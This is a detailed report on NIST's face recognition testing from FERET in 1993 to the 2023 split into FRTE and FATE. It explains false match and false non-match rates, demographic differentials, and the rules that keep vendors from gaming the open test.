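# NIST's tests of face recognition algorithms: how testing for buyers and policymakers produced methods of measurement, and what this suggests for government tests of frontier AI

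## How face recognition works and what a test of it measures

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person, or finds one person in a large collection of photographs. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to compare travelers with their passport photos, and police forces use it to search mugshot databases. US government bodies, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have tested face recognition algorithms since the 1990s. NIST's main program began in 2000 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). In 2023 NIST split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE).

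NIST describes its face recognition tests as a source of information for government and law enforcement agencies that must decide where and how to deploy the technology. NIST officials also say the tests advanced the science of measurement. That claim matters outside biometrics because governments now test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for similarly practical reasons and with much less settled methods.

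### From a photo to a decision

A face recognition algorithm first finds the face in a photo and aligns it. A second component, typically a neural network, then converts the face into a feature vector (also called a template or an embedding), a list of numbers that encodes what is distinctive about the face. The developer has trained the network on photos labeled by identity, so that photos of the same person tend to produce similar vectors and photos of different people tend to produce different ones. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) stress in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that the algorithm has no built-in notion of any particular person, and that in use it mostly processes faces that were not in its training data.

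The algorithm then compares the vectors from two photos and produces a similarity score, a number that is higher when the faces are more alike. The system declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold.

Nobody can interpret a similarity score without knowing which algorithm produced it. Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who runs the tests, reports in *Face Recognition* (2026) the scores several algorithms gave two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from Idemia gave the pair 6803.72, and one from Paravision gave it 0.4118. Both scores were strong matches, since photos of two different people would score that high less than once in two million comparisons. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair 0.562, higher than Paravision's score, but failed to match them.

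A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the photos show the same person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* says this explicitly, and adds that thresholds depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. An agency that upgrades its software and keeps its old threshold may therefore change its error rates without noticing. The system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy.

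Face recognition has two uses. Verification, or one-to-one (1:1) comparison, checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a gate compares a traveler's face with the photo in a passport. Identification, or one-to-many (1:N) search, compares one photo with a database of N enrolled people and returns the closest candidates. Identification is harder because, when the person is not in the database, the algorithm has to give low scores to all N people who are. The error rates for identification, called the false positive and false negative identification rates (FPIR and FNIR), follow the same logic as the verification rates below.

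Face classification is a different technology from face recognition. A classifier takes one photo and assigns it to a category, such as male or female. Closely related software estimates a quantity, such as age. Neither compares two people. Two studies from MIT, which found that commercial classifiers often misjudged the sex of black women, became standard evidence that face *recognition* was biased. Grother and his coauthors objected, correctly, that the studies had not tested recognition, but accepted them as a cautionary tale about how much a person's demographic group can affect software that processes faces. Their own 2019 study found large differences between groups in recognition too. In 2023 NIST adopted two names that separate the technologies. FRTE covers who is in a picture, and FATE covers what can be said about the picture, including the age of the person in it.

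### The two error rates

Grother explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can state the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm. An algorithm can fail to match two photos of the same person, or it can wrongly match photos of two different people, and a figure that combines these errors doesn't show how often the algorithm makes each one.

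To measure both, a tester needs photos of people whose identities are known. The tester forms genuine comparisons, in which both photos show the same person, and impostor comparisons, in which they show two different people. (The term "impostor" doesn't imply bad intent here.) The algorithm should receive the pairs in random order, so that the order doesn't reveal which kind each pair is. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that score below the threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that score at or above it.

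With N genuine scores u and M impostor scores v, and a threshold T, Grother and colleagues write the two rates as

$$\text{FNMR}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(u_i - T)$$

$$\text{FMR}(T) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} H(v_j - T)$$

H is a step function that equals 1 when the number in its brackets is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so each sum counts the scores that reach the threshold.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 genuine comparisons and 5 of them score below the threshold. The FNMR is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The tester also runs 1,000,000 impostor comparisons, and 100 of them score at or above the same threshold. The FMR is 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001.

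The second figure, the FMR, is the share of impostor comparisons that the algorithm wrongly declares to be matches, which is different from the share of declared matches that are wrong. In this example the algorithm declared 1,095 matches (995 correct and 100 false), so about 9% of its matches were wrong. If the tester had run ten million impostor comparisons at the same FMR, there would have been 1,000 false matches, and about half of all declared matches would have been wrong even though the algorithm was no worse. How far anyone can trust a match in the field depends on how often impostors turn up, which a laboratory test cannot measure.

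Now suppose the system's owner finds 100 false matches too many and raises the threshold until only 10 of the impostor comparisons reach it. The FMR falls to 0.00001. But any genuine pairs that scored between the old threshold and the new one now fail to match. If there are 7 of them, the FNMR rises from 0.005 to 0.012. Raising the threshold never adds matches, so it can only lower the FMR and raise the FNMR, or leave either unchanged. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. An error trade-off curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes, and is the usual way to show how well an algorithm performs.

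This also lets testers compare algorithms whose scores use different scales. They rank an algorithm's impostor scores from highest to lowest and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them is at or above it. In the example, the hundredth-highest impostor score is the threshold for an FMR of 0.0001, whether that score is 0.4 or 6,800. Setting a second algorithm's threshold in the same way gives both the same FMR, so their FNMRs can be compared directly. Systems in use typically have a target FMR between one in a hundred and one in a million.

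Measuring rates that low takes a great many comparisons. If a test produces no false matches in M independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/M, a rate at which a test would produce no false matches about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million impostor comparisons therefore cannot support a claim of one false match in a million, roughly the figure Apple gives for Face ID, its phone-unlocking system; the tester would need at least three million. Grother and his coauthors add that the real minimum is somewhat higher, since testers reuse the same photos in many pairs and the comparisons are not independent. The FNMR in the example is even less certain. Five failures in 1,000 genuine comparisons are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true FNMR anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.012.

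The result also depends on which strangers the tester pairs up. A random pair might be a young woman and an old man, whom almost any algorithm can tell apart. The same 2019 report cites a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race gave a false match rate a hundred times higher than random pairing did. NIST now specifies impostor pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity. A false match rate published without its pairing rule is close to useless, because a developer could get a much lower rate by pairing people at random.

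### Who bears each error

The harm from an error depends on where the system is installed. Suppose a door lock compares a person's face with the photo on file for their badge. At an FNMR of 0.005 and 1,000 entries a day, the lock turns away about five legitimate people a day, who are annoyed and try again. A false match lets in a stranger with a stolen badge, and the harm falls on the building's owner. If hardly anyone tries to get in this way, the FNMR may be the only rate that matters in practice.

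At a border gate with 100,000 travelers a day, the same FNMR means about 500 people must try again or see an officer. A false match means someone has crossed on another person's passport, which is a problem for the state, possibly a serious one.

Searches can reverse this pattern. When a consulate searches its records to check whether it previously refused an applicant under another name, a miss helps the refused applicant and hurts the state, while a false match may lead the consulate to accuse an innocent applicant of fraud.

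In a police search, a false match can harm someone who has no connection with the case. Police search a database using a photo from a crime scene, the search returns the wrong person, and that person may face questioning or arrest. When the search misses, investigators lose a lead. The miss benefits whoever is in the photo, guilty or not, and if that person is guilty, the public is harmed.

But police searches for leads often have no working threshold. Grother and his coauthors describe investigative searches in which the operator sets the threshold to zero, so that the system returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever is in the photo. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then returns false candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% by design. Such searches rely on a human reviewer's judgment to protect innocent people, and a test of the algorithm doesn't measure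 that judgment.

No threshold suits all of these uses, and choosing one means deciding whose inconvenience or danger matters more. A testing laboratory has no special authority to make that decision, and NIST does not try to make it.

### What NIST does, and what "measurement science" means

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American industry had what NIST (2009) calls "a second-rate measurement infrastructure", behind those of Britain and Germany. It is now a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce, so it cannot ban or license face recognition products. It runs the algorithms that developers submit, publishes the error rates under the developers' names, and leaves agencies to judge whether the rates are low enough for their purposes. Grother states that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement.

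NIST therefore sets no pass mark for use, but it does set one for entry to its search test. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, October 2026) reports that newcomers must first reach a minimum accuracy in verification. Meeting this requirement does not mean that NIST approves a developer's product. According to Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight*, agencies across the federal government rely on the published results when they evaluate systems, so a developer can lose sales because of a poor result even though NIST has not prohibited anything.

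Measurement science means having defined quantities, repeatable procedures for measuring them, known uncertainty, and shared standards for reporting the results. The false match rate has all of these. Its definition is exact, down to what happens when a score equals the threshold. Testers have a procedure for forming the pairs and setting the threshold, and they can say how small a rate a given number of comparisons will support. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, sets the vocabulary. It reserves the similar term "false accept rate" for transactions that may include several attempts, because someone who gets three tries at a door has a different chance of getting through than someone who gets one.

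This report examines the claim that tests run for buyers and policymakers produced these methods of measurement. Chuck Romine, then director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, gave the official version in his February 2020 testimony to Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*. He said that NIST's tests advance the science of measurement because they give testers scientific grounds for choosing what to measure and how. He added that many of the international standards for biometric testing published since 2006 draw on NIST's technical contributions. Romine was speaking for his own laboratory to the body that funds it, so his testimony is more a statement of the claim than evidence for it.

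The technical papers that came out of the tests are better evidence. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) set out the metrics used in the government's 2002 test of commercial systems, which was for prospective buyers, and presented them as suitable for any recognition test that archives all its similarity scores. They also showed that verification is mathematically a special case of searching a watch list, where the list contains one person.

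The claim that testing for buyers and policymakers produced methods of measurement needs narrowing. Statisticians had distinguished false positives from false negatives decades before anyone tested a face recognition algorithm. NIST's tests may have added agreed ways to pair the photos, set the threshold, bound the uncertainty and report differences between groups. The claim holds to the extent that these methods were first developed in a test that somebody needed for a decision, and that people with no stake in that decision later adopted them.

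## The first government tests, 1993 to 2006

The US military paid for the first government tests of face recognition as part of its work against drug trafficking. In 1993 the Defense Department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office started the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) program. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the program aimed to develop automatic face recognition that could help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff.

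At that stage the office was paying for research and had nothing to buy. It needed to know whether the research was making progress, but nobody could tell from the published results. Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1998) point out in *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* that papers often reported more than 95% correct recognition, but usually on fewer than 50 people. Few groups used the same photos or the same scoring, so readers couldn't compare algorithms.

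### FERET: photos that developers had not seen

The program began by taking its own photos. In 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, photographers took 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people, some of whom came back more than two years after their first sitting. Researchers received 503 of the 1,564 sets of photos. The government withheld the rest, which introduced sequestered data to face recognition testing. A developer who has the test photos can adjust an algorithm until it does well on them, and the score then poorly predicts how it will do on new faces. The separation was incomplete, however, because the 1996 test used photos from both portions.

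FERET held tests in August 1994, March 1995 and September 1996, though some groups took the third test in March 1997. Most entrants in the third test were universities, including MIT, Maryland and Southern California. A member of the FERET team visited each group and supervised for up to three days while the group ran its algorithm.

Each algorithm received a target set of 3,323 photos of "known" faces and a query set of 3,816 "unknown" ones, and scored the similarity of every pair. The testers then chose a gallery from the target set, typically one photo per person, and a probe set of photos to look up in it. Because they already had all the scores, they could form any number of galleries and probe sets without running the algorithms again. One combination might test photos from different days, another a change of lighting, and a third a larger gallery.

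This worked only under two rules. Every photo had a random name, so an algorithm could not use file names to match photos of the same person. Developers also had to finish training before the test, so an algorithm could not adapt to a particular gallery.

The photos also had to be of the right difficulty. If a test is too easy, all the algorithms score near the top and developers are only tuning their settings. If it is too hard, they all fail and nobody learns which problems are within reach. Phillips and colleagues called this the "three bears" problem and dealt with it by including photos of varying difficulty.

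The best fully automatic algorithm ranked the right person first for 78% of probes in August 1994, 93% in March 1995, 87% in September 1996 and 95% in March 1997. These figures have no matching false match rate because everyone in the probe set was also in the gallery, so the algorithms never had to reject a stranger. *The FERET Verification Testing Protocol for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Rizvi, Phillips and Moon, 1998) sets out a separate procedure for verification. Matching was also easier because the probe and gallery photos came from the same sitting. On photos from different days, the University of Southern California's algorithm stayed at 57% to 58% from 1995 to 1997.

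The top score fell from 93% in 1995 to 87% in 1996, but the gallery had grown from 831 people to 1,196, so the scores alone don't show whether face recognition got worse. An experiment within the third test showed how much scores depended on which people were in the gallery. The testers split the gallery into groups of about 200 and scored photos from different days. The average score across algorithms ranged from 24% to 69% depending on the group, and one of Maryland's algorithms placed anywhere from third to ninth out of ten. A buyer who had seen results for only one of those groups could easily have picked the wrong algorithm.

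### FRVT 2000: testing products

By 2000 there were dozens of commercial systems, and government agencies kept asking the counterdrug office how well these worked. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001) add in *Evaluation Report* that vendors and would-be customers were quoting outstanding accuracy figures without giving details of the tests behind them. The counterdrug office, the National Institute of Justice and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) therefore sponsored the first Face Recognition Vendor Test. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000* (2010), NIST designed the test but was not yet in charge of it; two Navy centers, at Dahlgren and Crane, directed and administered it.

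Any company selling a face recognition system in the United States could enter the test. Eight signed up and three dropped out, one of them because it considered the test too unconstrained for its current product. The remaining five each had 72 hours to compare 13,872 photos with one another, for a total of more than 192 million comparisons. The largest experiment covered 1,196 people.

Two of the five companies ran out of time, one after about 9,000 photos and the other after about 4,000. The organizers considered six ways to handle this, including publishing whatever the two had finished. They left both companies out of the accuracy results, because a company that had spent longer on each photo might have gained an advantage.

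Vendors operated their own machines under supervision because one had complained about an earlier test. In 1998 the Crane staff had tried out that vendor's system themselves, and the vendor complained that they had used the wrong settings. It offered to return with its own test plan and data and write a replacement report.

The FRVT 2000 report grew out of agencies' questions about what to buy, but Blackburn and colleagues insist that it is not a buyer's guide. They present it as the first of three stages of testing. A technology evaluation compares algorithms on identical photos, a scenario evaluation then tests complete systems in a simulated setting, and an operational evaluation tests the preferred system on site. FRVT 2000 also included a small scenario evaluation of access control, in which three people walked toward a camera in time with a metronome.

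### FRVT 2002: visa photos and the new border laws

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave NIST a role in border biometrics. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required the Attorney General and the Secretary of State to develop, through NIST, a technology standard for verifying the identity of people who apply for US visas or use them to enter the country. The Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act of May 2002 required new visas to use biometric identifiers by October 2004. It also required NIST, the Attorney General and the Secretary of State to report jointly to Congress on what would be needed to do this.

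These laws made the accuracy of face recognition urgent, but they called for a standard and a report, and neither ordered FRVT 2002. The organizers announced the test in April 2002, before the second law passed. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) describes NIST's separate evaluation of fingerprint systems as a Patriot Act mandate.

The list of backers shows which organizations wanted the results. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) lists six sponsors: DARPA, the State Department, the FBI, the National Institute of Justice, the Transportation Security Administration and NIST. Ten other bodies supported the test, including the US immigration service, Australian Customs and the Canadian Passport Office. Staff from NIST, DARPA, the counterdrug office and the Navy ran it at the Dahlgren naval base in July and August 2002.

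The State Department supplied 121,589 photos of 37,437 Mexican visa applicants, at least three of each person. Consular offices had taken these photos in the course of ordinary business, whereas FERET's were taken for research, so the error rates applied to photos that an agency actually held. In operational records, however, a clerk may have filed one person under two identities, and a correct match between them would then count as a false match. Having at least three photos under each identity made this less likely, because the clerk would have had to make the same mistake three times.

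Entry was free and open to universities as well as companies, but all ten entrants were companies. They brought their own hardware and staff. Eight took the main test, which required about 15 billion comparisons in 11 days.

Reports from this period give a "verification rate", which is 1 minus the FNMR, at a given "false accept rate", which corresponds to the FMR. The best systems, from Cognitec and Identix, had an FNMR of 10% at an FMR of 1%, and of 18% at an FMR of 0.1%. The weakest of the eight had an FNMR of 66% at an FMR of 1%. In a smaller test with other photos, the best system had an FNMR of 46% at an FMR of 1% when one of the two photos was taken outdoors, even if both were taken on the same day.

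Agencies choosing a biometric for visas also wanted a comparison with fingerprints. In a companion study, NIST ran a fingerprint matcher comparable to 1998 commercial products on single index fingerprints from 6,000 people. Faces and fingerprints did about equally well at a false match rate of 1%. Fingerprints did better at lower rates, which matter most in searches of large databases.

Searches also produced a scientific result. The best system ranked the right person first 85% of the time in a database of 800 people and 73% of the time in one of 37,437. (Everyone searched for was in the database, so again there is no false match rate.) Each doubling of the database cost two to three percentage points. An existing model treated a search of N people as N independent verifications. If each comparison has the same small chance e of producing a wrong answer, the share of correct searches is

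$$P(N) = (1-e)^N$$

If e is set so that 85% of searches are correct with 800 people, the model predicts that about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, will be correct with 37,437. This was far too low. A more elaborate model by Phillips and colleagues predicted the right pattern of decline, but its predictions were still too low. They thought this was probably because it also assumed that the scores were independent.

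Police and border agencies often search a watch list without knowing whether the person is on it. In these searches, the best system detected and correctly identified 77% of listed people when the list had 25 names and 56% when it had 3,000. Both results were at a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of searches for people not on the list wrongly flagged them. The advice was to keep watch lists short.

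### Sex and age in the 2002 results

Earlier face recognition tests had varied the lighting, the pose and the time between photos, but had not compared groups of people. The visa archive made such comparisons possible. It included years of birth, so the age analysis needed little extra data. It evidently lacked usable records of sex, because Karen Marshall of NIST classified tens of thousands of faces by hand. The findings were a by-product of a test with other purposes, but someone at NIST thought they were worth that effort.

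In searches for people known to be in the 37,437-person database, the top systems correctly identified men 6 to 9 percentage points more often than women. Older people were easier to identify than younger ones. On average, the top three systems identified 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42.

If the women in the archive had been younger than the men, age alone might have explained the gap between the sexes. The testers therefore compared men and women within each age group, and repeated the analysis with equal numbers of men and women at each age. Age and sex each still had an effect, and the gap between the sexes narrowed with age.

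For verification, the testers set a single threshold, the score that gave a false match rate of 1% across everyone, and measured both error rates separately for men and women. They could have adjusted the threshold for each group until the false match rates were equal, but a single threshold was more realistic because an installed system usually has one for everyone. This approach remains the basis for measuring demographic differentials. All eight systems correctly matched two images of the same man more often than two images of the same woman. Four systems made fewer false matches for men, and the other four made fewer for women.

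Phillips and colleagues noted that the difference in verification rates was much larger than the difference in false match rates. That is true in percentage points, but percentage points can understate differences in false matches. If one group has a false match rate of 1% and another has 2%, the gap is one percentage point, but people in the second group face twice the risk of a false match. NIST's 2019 study found its largest differences in false matches.

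They did not know why men were easier to recognize. They suggested that women's appearance might vary more from day to day, and that the photos used to train the algorithms might have contributed. An earlier study of 130 people, however, had found women easier to recognize. The archive offered little evidence about race, because nearly everyone in it was Mexican. The 629 people born in China seemed easier to recognize than those born in Mexico, but the group was too small for a detailed study. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report* (Grother, 2004) later gave results for an ethnic subpopulation.

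The resulting engineering advice, given in March 2003, was that before putting a system into service, an agency should estimate its performance for the mix of people who will use it. Group differences became a political issue for face recognition only much later.

### FRVT 2006 and the fall in error

Error rates on comparable verification experiments fell by about half between the 2000 and 2002 tests. Phillips and colleagues give no false match rate with that estimate, which makes it hard to use. The evidence for 2002 to 2006 is much better.

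In the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a development project that ran from 2004 to 2006, the government set developers a target of cutting the 2002 error rate by a factor of ten. Participants knew who was in the photos and reported their own results, so someone else had to check those results. NIST, which by then was running FRVT, said this was one purpose of the 2006 test. The Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Director of National Intelligence's technology center and two other bodies sponsored it. Universities, research institutes and companies could enter, and they sent their algorithms to NIST instead of bringing machines to a naval base.

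*FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) reports that, at an FMR of 0.1%, the FNMR of leading algorithms fell from 20% in 2002 to 1% in 2006. But the photos had also improved. The eyes were about 75 pixels apart in the visa photos used in 2002 and about 400 pixels apart in the best photos used in 2006, which also had more consistent lighting. An agency with old visa photos therefore could not expect an FNMR of 1%.

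NIST could separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better photos because it still had the photos and scoring procedure from 2002. It ran the new algorithms on the same 121,589 photos. Toshiba's algorithm reached an FNMR of about 2.5% at an FMR of 0.1%, and four others reached about 5%. Phillips and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had cut errors by a factor of four to six. Since the total improvement was twentyfold, better photos must account for the remaining factor of roughly three to five.

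| Test | Photos | Best result | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERET, March 1997 | Same sitting, gallery of 1,196 people | Wrong person ranked first in 5% of searches | None, since everyone was in the gallery |
| FRVT 2002 | Visa photos | FNMR 10% | 1% |
| FRVT 2002 | Visa photos | FNMR 18% | 0.1% |
| FRVT 2002 | Indoor against outdoor, same day | FNMR 46% | 1% |
| FRVT 2006 | The 2002 visa photos again | FNMR about 2.5% | 0.1% |
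| FRVT 2006 | New high-resolution photos, controlled lighting | FNMR about 1% | 0.1% |
| FRVT 2006 | New photos, controlled against uncontrolled lighting | FNMR 10% to 13% | 0.1% |

In 2000, Blackburn and colleagues had seen how difficult it was to measure progress from one test to the next. A tester can either run old algorithms on the new test or include the old test in the new one. They couldn't get the old algorithms, so they reused FERET photos. This gave an advantage to companies that had worked with those photos before, so for that part of the test the organizers published only the best score and didn't compare vendors. Vendors' individual results came from newer photos. Test photos become less useful as developers learn their properties, so a tester who wants to reuse a set in four years has to keep it from developers.

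The 2006 report also states that performance improved by two orders of magnitude from 1993 to 2006, at an FMR of 0.1%. A hundredfold fall in the error rate to 1% implies that the 1993 algorithm missed most genuine pairs, which is believable. But the comparison joins three different sets of photos. On the FERET photos, which were used to test both the 1993 and 1997 algorithms, the error rate fell by only about a third. Between 1997 and 2002, the cameras, lighting and algorithms all changed, so the hundredfold figure does not measure the gain from algorithms alone.

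### Which methods were new

Much of the method came from other fields. The error trade-off curve came from signal detection theory, and speech recognition researchers had been testing on unseen recordings since the 1980s. FRVT 2000 and 2002 followed rules from a 2000 article by Phillips and three coauthors, two of whom also wrote about NIST's tests of speaker recognition. The rules called for independent testers, unseen data, published methods and a suitable level of difficulty. For FRVT 2006, the testers borrowed a method from psychology. Twenty-six undergraduates looked at 80 pairs of faces for two seconds each and judged whether they showed the same person. At an FMR of 5%, six of the seven algorithms did at least as well as the students. But the testers had picked pairs that about half of the algorithms got right, so the result is weak evidence of how people perform on ordinary pairs.

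Other methods grew out of the tests themselves. FERET's third test began the practice of collecting every similarity score and forming galleries afterward. The measure of how often the right person appears among the top k candidates follows the way police search mugshots, where an officer can look through several faces. FRVT 2002 added the first detailed analysis of watch lists across several systems. To show how much results depend on who is in the gallery, its testers also formed 12 separate galleries of 3,000 people each and plotted the spread of both error rates, a new approach. They did this partly because, as of 2003, biometrics still had no accepted method for calculating confidence intervals.

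Some of these methods soon spread. NIST applied the 2002 test's data format to fingerprints, and British guidance on biometric testing adopted the three-stage plan. Neither adopter was fully independent of the tests, since the UK Biometric Working Group also supported FRVT 2002. FERET's photos are a better example of use by people who weren't buying face recognition systems. By early 2001 the program had sent its development set to more than 100 outside groups.

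## The test that has stayed open since 2017

Until 2017 the US government tested face recognition in occasional contests. Developers prepared for announced dates, and a report came out months later. According to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*, the contests were two to four years apart, and the last was in 2014. An agency could easily be reading results for software that the developer had already replaced. A developer who missed the dates, or sent in a version with a bug, might wait years for another chance.

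In February 2017 NIST opened a verification test with no closing date. Developers could enter at any time, but no more than once every 120 days. NIST ran the entries in order of arrival and posted each result when it was ready, as it already did in a fingerprint test called MINEX III. Identity Week reports that NIST wanted its tests to fit developers' schedules better. NIST also began publishing reports more often. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), published that April, was the fifteenth edition since June 2017, and the editions had come out about every seven weeks.

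In an open test, the tester has to hold conditions steady for years while the algorithms, the computers and some of the photos change, because people will compare an entry from 2026 with one from 2019. A contest doesn't have this problem, since all entrants face the same photos in the same few weeks and the comparison is finished when the report comes out.

### One submission, step by step

To enter, a developer must first submit a signed agreement. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* gives the rules for the search test as of January 2021. The test is open to companies, research institutions and universities. Someone with authority to commit the organization must sign, and so must someone who knows the software in detail. In 2021 they also had to attach business cards and mail the paper original to Maryland, and NIST refused applications from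 Gmail or Hotmail addresses. These precautions make sense because NIST doesn't allow anonymous entries and publishes every result under the entrant's name. NIST now takes the signed agreement through an online form, which it also uses for the iris recognition test described in its *IREX 10*.

The developer then writes its software to fit NIST's interface, a published list of C++ functions that NIST's test program will call. Of the two most important functions for verification, one turns a photo into a template and the other compares two templates and returns a similarity score. The developer decides how those functions work internally. For the iris test, NIST also provides a dummy version that runs but doesn't recognize anyone, so that developers can check that the interface works before they add the recognition code.

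Next, the developer compiles the software into a library, a form that a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. The developer runs the library on a small validation set, then encrypts and digitally signs the library and sends it to NIST with the validation results. NIST can repeat the validation run to confirm that the software behaves the same way on its machines. NIST promises to protect the library as proprietary information and not to share it without written permission.

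NIST tests the algorithm as a black box and doesn't ask for the source code or the training photos. The developer never sees the test photos, which stay at NIST, and nobody from the company is in the room during the test.

The photos come from government files. The August 2017 edition of the verification report, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), lists visa photos, mugshots and images of child exploitation among its sets. Investigators need to identify victims and offenders in the exploitation images. No company could lawfully collect such a set to test its own product, so the market couldn't supply this test, but a government laboratory can.

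NIST's program calls the template function for each photo and the comparison function for each pair, and stores the scores. It sets the threshold for a chosen false match rate and calculates the false non-match rate at that threshold. NIST then notifies the developer and publishes the results online. The developer may advertise the results if it adds a sentence saying that NIST does not endorse the product. It can enter again after four calendar months, the current version of the 120-day rule.

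### How the rules prevent gaming

Developers have a commercial reason to make their algorithms look better than they are, and they could hide tricks in software that NIST doesn't inspect. Several of the rules make such tricks useless without requiring NIST to examine the software's inner workings.

Genuine and impostor pairs reach the software in random order. If all the genuine pairs came first, a program could ignore the faces, count the pairs, and switch from high scores to low ones when the impostor pairs began.

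NIST also counts a failure to process a photo as a score of zero. Some photos are so dark or blurred that the software can't find a face in them, and a developer would like to leave these out of the results. Suppose a test has 1,000 genuine pairs, and 20 of them include a very poor photo. An algorithm that tries every pair misses 8 of those 20 and 5 of the other 980, so its FNMR is 13/1,000, or 1.3%. The developer then makes the software refuse the poor photos. If the tester leaves refusals out, the FNMR falls to 5/980, or 0.5%, although the software has become less useful. If the tester scores them as zero, all 20 pairs count as misses and the FNMR rises to 25/1,000, or 2.5%.

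Zero is the right score for an impostor pair, so software would still benefit from refusing if it could refuse only impostor pairs. The pairs are in random order, so it can't pick out the impostors without recognizing the faces. Each rule would be much weaker without the other.

A test of face recognition in video takes the same approach. In slides for developers, NIST explains that it records a miss unless the right person appears on the list of candidates with a score at or above the threshold. A miss may mean that the software failed to find the face, lost track of the person, or compared the faces badly. NIST doesn't report separate figures for those steps, so a developer gets no credit if its software finds faces but can't recognize them.

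Another rule prevents developers from taking the test privately and publishing only their good results. A developer can withdraw without any public record until NIST receives the software. After that, NIST publishes whatever it finds.

The four-month wait probably has a lot to do with NIST's workload, but it also makes it harder for developers to fit their algorithms to the hidden photos. Developers learn a little about those photos from every published score. If they could enter every day, they could make many small changes and keep whichever ones raised the score. With three entries a year, a company that entered at every opportunity from February 2017 would have had only about 30 attempts by the end of 2026.

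NIST can keep its own photos secret, but it can't check whether a developer trained on other photos of the same people. The agreement also requires only that an entry be stable, not that it be in use or on sale, so a company may enter an algorithm that is more accurate than its product but too slow to sell. The trade-off between speed and accuracy can be large. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) describes two NEC algorithms in the search test, one of which prepared templates much faster than the other but missed twenty times as often. NIST publishes processing times as well as error rates, which helps, but a buyer still has to ask the vendor which version is for sale.

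### Who takes part and who pays

Entering takes a developer's time but little money. The agreement for the search test lists no fee, and NIST describes the iris test as free of charge. Entrants give up any claim to compensation for their equipment, travel or labor, and they get no special treatment in government contracts for taking part.

Participation grew quickly under these terms. Ten companies took part in FRVT 2002. By September 2022, 296 developers had submitted 814 algorithms to the verification test since 2017, and 105 developers had submitted 369 algorithms to the search test since 2018, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*.

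The entrants include companies and universities from several countries. In the first months of 2020, NIST (2020) added verification results for newcomers such as Acer, and for returning developers that included Intel, China Electronics Import-Export Corporation and ITMO University in St. Petersburg. Imperial College London entered the search test in the same period. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reports that in July 2025 the entrants included Hyundai Motor Company, and that the Kazakh developer QazSmartVision led several categories. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Vietnam's FPT Telecom first appeared in early 2026. A US agency would have had trouble arranging a trial of all these developers' software by itself, and many of them would have had no reason to agree to one.

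Other agencies support the work, often with photos as well as money. In a 2021 report on face recognition for travel and immigration, Grother and colleagues thank US Customs and Border Protection, which runs the border checks, for its support, and two other offices of the Department of Homeland Security for discussions and image data. This support brings practical needs into the test, because when a border agency supplies border photos, the results describe something close to its own problem.

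The arrangement also limits what NIST can test. Banks and websites now ask customers to photograph themselves and their driver's licenses, and NIST would like to test algorithms on such pictures. But Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* reports that NIST doesn't have access to the right data. NIST may be unable to test even an important use of face recognition if no agency has the photos.

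### The split of 2023

By 2023 NIST's face recognition testing program also covered a good deal besides recognition. In July of that year NIST split it into FRTE, for recognition, and FATE, for other kinds of analysis. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page that NIST has since updated, says the split was meant to clarify the scope and goals of the testing. The rules for entering stayed the same.

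FRTE took over verification and search, along with a test that combines faces with irises and a demonstration on twins. FATE took over the rest, which Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* lists as age estimation, photo quality, and the detection of morphs and presentation attacks. A morph is a blend of two people's faces that may let both use one passport. In a presentation attack, someone holds up a picture or wears a disguise to fool the camera.

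Paravision, which sells face recognition, welcomed the change, arguing that putting all these tests under one name had encouraged the public to confuse recognition with age estimation and emotion detection. The company has an interest in distinguishing its product from less popular ones, but the dispute over the MIT studies of sex classification had shown that the confusion was real.

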